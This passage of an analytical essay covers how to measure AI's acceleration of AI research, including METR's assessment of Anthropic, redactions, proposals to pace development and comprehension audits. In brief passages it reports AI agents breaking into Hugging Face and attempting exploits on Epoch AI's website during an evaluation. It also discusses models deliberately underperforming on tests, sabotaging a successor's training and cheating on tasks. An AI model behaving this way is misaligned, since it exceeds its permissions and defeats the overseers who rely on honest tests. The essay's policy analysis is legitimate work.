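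The two numbers also refer to different periods. The 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025, while the 80% describes the end of that year. If AI's share averaged 50% over the year, the AI-attributable acceleration was only about 1.5. But the pace in October 2026 may have been higher than the year's average, which would raise the current figure.

The choice of baseline alone can change whether a company crosses the threshold. Suppose Larkfield's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, again with 80% of the increase due to AI. The AI-attributable acceleration is about 1.7. With a baseline of 12 points a year, which would be fairer if the earlier period was unusually slow, it drops to about 1.5. If Larkfield instead includes an even slower year and arrives at a baseline of 8 points, it rises to 2.1, and the company crosses the threshold without any change in its current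 research.

Anthropic's actual threshold requires AI to account for only a substantial part of a doubling, not all of it. An 80% share of the increase would easily qualify, but 1.9 times the old pace is just short of double. The ratio is lower still against the policy's other baseline, the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. If the remaining 20% of the increase would have happened anyway, that baseline is 1.18 times the old pace, and current progress is only 1.6 times as fast as the baseline.

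The central estimate is below the threshold if Anthropic counts only what it has already observed. But the policy's wording is "observe or expect", and METR saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate further.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already met the threshold when she published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* on 6 November (Cotra, 2026). She had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report, and based her view on her reading of METR's public report and Anthropic's policy. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met.

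Her reading is easier to defend from expected progress than from the 1.9 figure alone. The declaration suggests that it was misleading to tell the public "not yet by a factor of 2" in August. It does not prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 6 November, or in July, since the company could have changed its forecast in the meantime.

Cotra also points out that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. We cannot tell from METR's data whether it will compound. The data show one steeper line after October 2025, and extending that line gives steady progress at about twice the old pace. An explosion would require the line to keep getting steeper, which depends on the strength of the feedback loop and on bottlenecks that METR was unsure about.

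### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include much of the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

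These terms differ from those of earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, carried out a lighter check of another part of the August report for METR. Like the review of the February report, it gave Anthropic the right to stop publication altogether:

| Review | What METR had to work with | What Anthropic could do | What it removed |
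|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report (May 2026) | The report, extra internal documents and answers to questions | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report (October 2026) | The internal version of the report only | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment (November 2026) | Internal metrics, scores of unreleased models and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

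The reviewers saw far more evidence in November than before, but the public saw a smaller share of what the reviewers relied on. This is partly unavoidable, because detailed evidence about the pace of research is more sensitive than a summary of a staff survey. The number of redactions is therefore a bad measure of openness, since a company that shows reviewers nothing secret has nothing to redact.

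METR stressed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal" for such an important question. Because the evidence is ambiguous, readers have to trust METR both to have reported it honestly and to have weighed it well, and another careful team might have weighed it differently.

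METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has some reason to avoid offending it. METR showed little sign of this in the November documents, in which it criticised Anthropic's public report and disclosed the extent of the redactions. A second evaluator with the same access would still make the findings more credible.

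In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, although it was still weighing the pros and cons. He shared many of METR's conclusions.

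His argument is convincing for technical details. If METR had described a new training method that made Anthropic's research much more efficient, other companies could have copied it within weeks, and publishing it would not have made anyone safer. His argument is less convincing for broader figures. A range for AI's share of the acceleration in each quarter, for example, would help outsiders judge the 80% without telling a competitor how to train a model. Outsiders also cannot tell how many of the redactions protect the public and how many protect Anthropic's business, because the company's explanation covers both.

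A government could read the full report without publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Zvi agrees, arguing that Congress should want to see the complete version. A technical body would probably make better use of the report than a congressional committee, and would be less likely to leak it. The British AI Security Institute has suitable experts, and the European AI Office has the power to request information. Neither would have to take METR's judgement on trust, and Anthropic would not have to reveal its methods to competitors.

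### Anthropic's own analysis and the other companies

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy and what it would do to strengthen safety and security. Later statements covered parts of this. The filing of 10 November gave the company's position on the threshold but not the forecast behind it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei announced new precautions in his essay of 30 November, including a delay of at least six weeks before Anthropic began pretraining its next model.

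The promised analysis would be a useful check on METR only if it gave the baseline in index points per year, the results with and without unreleased models, and the pace Anthropic believes it would have reached without AI. It should also explain what changed between "not yet" in August and the declaration in November. Anthropic could provide all of this without revealing a training method.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and METR does not appear to have published anything comparable about OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 concerned the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Investigators can learn from the logs of such an incident how agents behaved and cooperated without learning whether they make OpenAI's research twice as fast. OpenAI's figures on its automated research intern still come only from the company.

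Outsiders can test a company's released models even if the company has not opened its records. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence from such tests and warn that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure. These tests can compare models from several companies but do not cover unreleased ones.

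## Which decisions the figures are meant to inform

Tests of released models can show that AI is getting better at research, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. Chan and colleagues designed their 14 metrics partly to help companies judge whether human review is keeping up with AI output, and to help governments decide whether to require a minimum of human involvement. No single figure serves every decision:

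| Decision | Figures it needs most | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| When to add security and review | Acceleration, and the share of AI output that nobody reviews | The unreviewed share |
| How much human involvement to require | Defects by level of review, and AI use in high-stakes decisions | Defect rates |
| How to split resources between safety and capability work | Computing power and uplift for each | Uplift of safety teams |
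| When to warn governments | Present and expected acceleration | The forecasts |
| Whether to slow development | Acceleration, compared with progress in safeguards and oversight | An agreed limit |

Company thresholds mostly depend on acceleration or on whether AI can replace researchers. These figures suit decisions about security, because a thief gains more from a model that speeds up research. They are a poor guide to decisions about reviewing the work of AI agents. Larkfield, the invented company, reviews 500 of the 1,000 changes its agents make each week. If the agents start making 2,000 changes a week and staff still review 500, the unreviewed share rises from 50% to 75%, even if Larkfield's models improve no faster than before.

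To decide where people must stay involved, Larkfield could compare the number of serious defects in 1,000 changes that a person checked and 1,000 similar ones that only AI checked. If it found 10 in the first sample and 12 in the second, human review of such changes would seem to add little. If it found 10 and 60, removing the human reviewers would be reckless. But defect counts do not show whether anyone understands the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

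The split between safety and capability work can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose Larkfield has 90 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers, and AI makes the first group three times as productive but the second only one and a half times. The ratio of capability work to safety work then doubles, from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. To restore it, Larkfield would have to move about eight people to safety. It could give the safety team more chips instead, but it would need to know how much the extra chips help.

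Governments need warning of an intelligence explosion early enough to act. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists the information officials should receive. To judge how likely an explosion is, officials would need to know how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour. To notice one starting, they would track AI's share of research contributions and the efficiency of algorithms. They would also need incident reports and an account of how each company decides to give AI a larger role in its research.

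In an intelligence explosion, AI could advance a long way between scheduled reports. Chan and colleagues calculate from historical estimates of the returns to research that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck emerged. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and a report filed every three months, as in California, would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The estimates are very uncertain, but they are a good reason to ask companies for forecasts and to agree on a response in advance.

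### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". This open letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that it would be possible to slow down. IFP, an American policy institute, said that the request was general enough to cover many policies and that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims.

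IFP suggests a more precise version, in which the government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Past that threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis.

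The AI Futures Project, which wrote a detailed forecast of AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August. The paper proposes starting with a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would then require them to use, for example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities.

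Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check these shares. They would not have to decide whether each project counted as safety research, which is often unclear. With a few exceptions, companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the safety share. A company that used the share to improve capabilities would therefore be paying for work that also benefited its rivals. Under the proposal, the safety share would start at about 5%, in case much of it went to capabilities anyway, and rise once the rule worked.

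These percentages would be a drastic change. Suppose Larkfield uses 40% of its chips for customers and 60% for research, and 6% of the research share goes to safety, as at Anthropic in one week of July. Safety gets 3.6% of all Larkfield's chips and capability research gets 56.4%. Under the rule, safety's share would rise about sevenfold and capability research would lose more than nine tenths of its computing power. Greenblatt's formula from earlier implies that, with the same amount of research labour, capabilities would improve about a third as fast as before. The real slowdown would probably be greater, because AI researchers also run on chips. But published safety research would help capabilities too. If it helped as much as another 5% of the chips, capabilities would improve at a little under half the original pace.

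As an alternative to fixed shares, AI Futures Project suggests that companies wait about nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. If Larkfield finished a model in January, its researchers could use it from October. Larkfield could sell the model immediately, so the public would see new models before they helped build their successors. The wait would also delay any attempt by a model to sabotage its successor's training. Auditors would need to inspect what each model was doing and judge whether it counted as AI research.

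AI Futures Project would ideally regulate risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. This would reward a company for choosing a safer training method even if it did not slow down. But three companies at that limit would together have about a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, if the risks were independent. AI Futures Project calls the limit enormously high, and defends it by estimating that an unrestrained race would be far more dangerous. The approach would require numerical risk estimates that existing outside reviews do not provide, and a hostile government could abuse a subjective estimate more easily than a rule about computing power.

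In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His proposals included capability checkpoints, which Bodkin and colleagues group with other conditions for pausing or adding safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to make this mandatory.

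Embedded evaluators could support any of these proposals, because the relevant figures exist only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues cite one precedent from another industry, the American nuclear regulator, which stations its own inspectors at power plants. An AI evaluator invited by a company has less power than such an inspector, because the company can withdraw the invitation. Outside evaluations can also go wrong. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November report on an incident in which AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website during a third-party safety evaluation.

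| Proposal | What someone would measure | Who would check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Left open | Left open | No known international agreement on pace |
| AI Futures Project, computing shares | Computing power for customers and published safety research | Auditors inside the company | Still a proposal |
| AI Futures Project, nine-month delay | Age of the models used for AI research | Auditors who can inspect the models' work | Still a proposal |
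| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Estimated monthly risk of catastrophe | Several independent assessors | Still a proposal |
| Amodei's essay | Model capabilities at checkpoints | Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI |

METR's eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data is the closest precedent for an embedded evaluation, but it began before the pledges, and METR had no access to the unreleased models. The most concrete slowdown tied to the debate is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Six weeks is short compared with nine months, and Anthropic can end the delay on its own.

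### The missing limit

A company could publish every figure in this debate and still have no reason to change what it does. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of an automation metric would indicate excessive risk and find no answer in the existing proposals. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a level at which its published figures on automation and oversight would trigger restrictions, so the share of research that Claude leads could rise from 26% to 60% without breaking any rule.

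The objection is weaker for acceleration, since Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace and one of OpenAI's tests is a fivefold increase. But numerical thresholds don't fully answer the objection if nobody can measure acceleration accurately, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows.

Researchers disagree about whether fixed limits are a good idea. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. According to the abstract, 20 of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but Bodkin and colleagues counted only 14 in the study's chart who ranked it as a serious or primary risk.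 Claude sorted the answers for the charts, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

Participants were split on red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One problem is that a line precise enough to measure may miss the danger. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, a ban on models that score above 90% on a coding test would be easy to enforce, but it might block a harmless model and allow a dangerous one that scores 85%.

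Self-improvement is hard to define in a rule because any AI system may contribute a little to the next one, if only by making a program run faster. Some participants thought enforcing such a rule would require unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that the line would be drawn too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be useful. A scientist at a leading AI company thought society might automate AI research and find that it was "not that big of a deal".

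Almost all participants favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on automation and on the internal use of models. Only five clearly preferred this to fixed limits, though often without being asked. Participants could therefore support both reports and a limit, and reports alone do not stop anything. The sample, drawn from 182 invited researchers, was small and not random. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds.

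A company can get around this problem by acting on a change in a figure instead of its level. Larkfield does not need to know the ideal share of unreviewed code to notice that the share has risen from 50% to 75%. It could commit in advance to adding no more agents after such a rise until reviewers catch up or an outside evaluator accepts its reasons for going ahead. Such a rule would miss a slow decline and treat a bad starting point as normal. It would still be better than no limit, and Larkfield could use what it learns to set a fixed limit later.

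Scientists had already proposed a different kind of limit in 2024, when participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued a consensus statement from Beijing. They opposed letting AI systems replicate or upgrade themselves unless people expressly approve and help. A company can satisfy the wording of this rule by having a person click "approve" on work that nobody has read. At automation level AL4, a human still approves the result, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that such approval means nothing unless the person understands what they are approving.

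### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding with "comprehension audits". The people responsible for a piece of AI research would explain it to independent auditors, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they could not explain it, the company would have to stop using the work until they could.

The auditors would spend months inside the company, following its experiments, code changes and plans for large training runs. They would select whole contributions, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, even those that had taken hundreds of agent runs. They would choose some for their importance or novelty, some because nobody seemed to have looked at them closely, and some at random. The team would hear about the audit only after the auditors had prepared their questions, and would meet with them too soon afterward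 to study.

Staff would need a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves and fails, and why they made the main decisions. They would also have to be familiar with the findings and analysis. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does internally, since nobody in the field fully can. One knowledgeable person for each important part would be enough. Staff could use AI to find and display documents during the meeting, but not to analyse the work or answer questions. The auditors would look for evidence that staff had this understanding when the team approved the work.

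Suppose Larkfield's agents rewrote the filter that keeps dangerous biology papers out of its training data. The engineers can describe the filter's design, but nobody can say what it does with scanned documents. If the auditors consider this a critical gap, the team fails the audit. Larkfield must then pause the release of every system that depends on the filter, including for internal use, until the team closes the gap and the auditors confirm the fix. After repeated failures, the team would lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw the affected systems. Individual researchers would face no penalty, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know. A team could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in place until the appeal was decided.

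A modest number of random audits could reveal a widespread lack of understanding. If staff don't adequately understand a quarter of contributions, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one such contribution. If the share is only 5%, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and a 99% chance requires 90. Random audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding the one badly understood change that matters most, for which auditors would have to rely on warning signs.

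Unlike the automation metrics, comprehension audits set a clear point at which work must stop. But auditors would still have to judge which gaps in understanding are critical, and a pass would not mean that the pace of research is safe, because a team may fully understand a change that doubles it. The audits are a way to limit the oversight gap, and a government worried about speed would also need another rule.

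Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, using roughly 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of setting up access. That is little enough time to justify a trial, especially at companies that have already promised to give evaluators access.

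### Signs of thinner review

Part of the case for the audits comes from data on public code. Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 organisations that develop AI software publicly, comparing their pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review before a project accepts them) in early 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted almost three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. By then, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the true share made with AI was probably higher.

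For contributors who did not submit changes on a huge scale, the share of pull requests that another person reviewed stayed fairly steady. It was around 80% where there was no sign of AI use and typically about eight percentage points lower where there was, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. The share fell for 42 accounts that used automation tools to submit large numbers of changes, from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% in 2026. The 2026 figure was about 40% when the comparison covered only projects active throughout.

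The larger change was that people reviewed code less closely. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had per thousand lines of code in early 2024, and 46% as many for other code.

A simple calculation suggests that reviewers were not working less. If contributors submit three times as much code and each line gets a bit more than a third as many comments, the total number of comments barely changes. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from slightly different groups of contributors, but the result is consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over much more code.

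Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. AI often writes more lines of code to do the same job, which lowers the number of comments per line even if reviewers are just as careful. A reviewer may also understand a change completely and have nothing to add. Open-source projects may differ from AI companies, which can pay people to review code and have other ways to check it. The data are a good reason to look for the same trend inside the companies, but they do not establish that it exists there.

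### Objections to acting on the figures

Companies have a reason to manipulate a figure once it has consequences. Under a rule based on capabilities, a company could train its models to underperform in tests of AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and by checking the company's records for signs that it trained them to underperform. Under a rule about computing shares, a company could pay a customer to generate training data and then buy the data back, so the proposal bans purchases of AI-generated data and training on customers' data. Whistleblowers and surprise inspections would help enforce these bans.

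Several figures together are harder to manipulate than one. If Larkfield mislabelled capability research as customer use, its reported research computing would fall while its models kept improving at the same pace, and an evaluator would ask why. But asking is difficult for an evaluator who depends on the company for money or continued access, so Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor.

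Another objection is that rivals will not slow down. Anthropic has argued that a good outcome depends partly on where the most capable systems are built first, and that democracies should lead. A law would solve the problem among American companies by binding them all equally, but it would not bind companies in China.

AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It believes China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted completely, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American algorithms and the outputs of American models. Slower American progress would therefore slow China too, and the United States could speed up again if its lead was about to disappear. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so a company that wins the race might have its model stolen soon afterwards.

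This reply justifies a short slowdown better than a long one. A one-year lead allows a delay of at most one year, and the estimate of the lead could be wrong. If China did not slow down too, the United States would use up its lead and have to race again from a weaker position. AI Futures Project accepts that a delay of several years would need an international agreement. IFP recommends that the American government use its existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

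The current American government opposes the kind of regulation that most of these proposals require, as its executive order of June 2026 indicates. The start-up Recursive openly pursues recursive self-improvement. It relies on automated reviews to catch AI systems that cheat on their tasks, but acknowledges that safety remains an open research problem. The scientist who doubted that automated research would be a big deal also warned that a ban could do harm by blocking future progress.

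Opponents make a strong point that slower AI development could delay new medicines and other inventions. Chan and colleagues add that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except a favourite. IFP shares this concern but argues that doing nothing is also politically risky. If something goes badly wrong, the public may demand cruder measures, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would also block harmless and useful applications.

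Sceptics also doubt that the danger is as great as the companies suggest. In 16 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, interviewees raised doubts about explosive growth, citing technical constraints such as limited computing power or data. Academics were generally more sceptical than company researchers, who see the latest models first but also work for firms with an incentive to exaggerate. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

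That result is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace skilled staff. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because AI can speed up research without fully automating it. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic also included unreleased models, which Epoch AI's benchmarks may not have covered.

The disagreement matters less for measures that have little downside if the sceptics are right. IFP would begin with these, for example by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year to study the problem. Even the effect of the nine-month delay depends partly on how much newer models speed up research. If Larkfield's newest model makes its research only 2% faster than a nine-month-old one would, the delay slows that research by about 2%. If the newest model would double the pace, the delay cuts it in half. The rule would therefore be a serious mistake mainly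 if AI greatly accelerated research and the results turned out to be safe.
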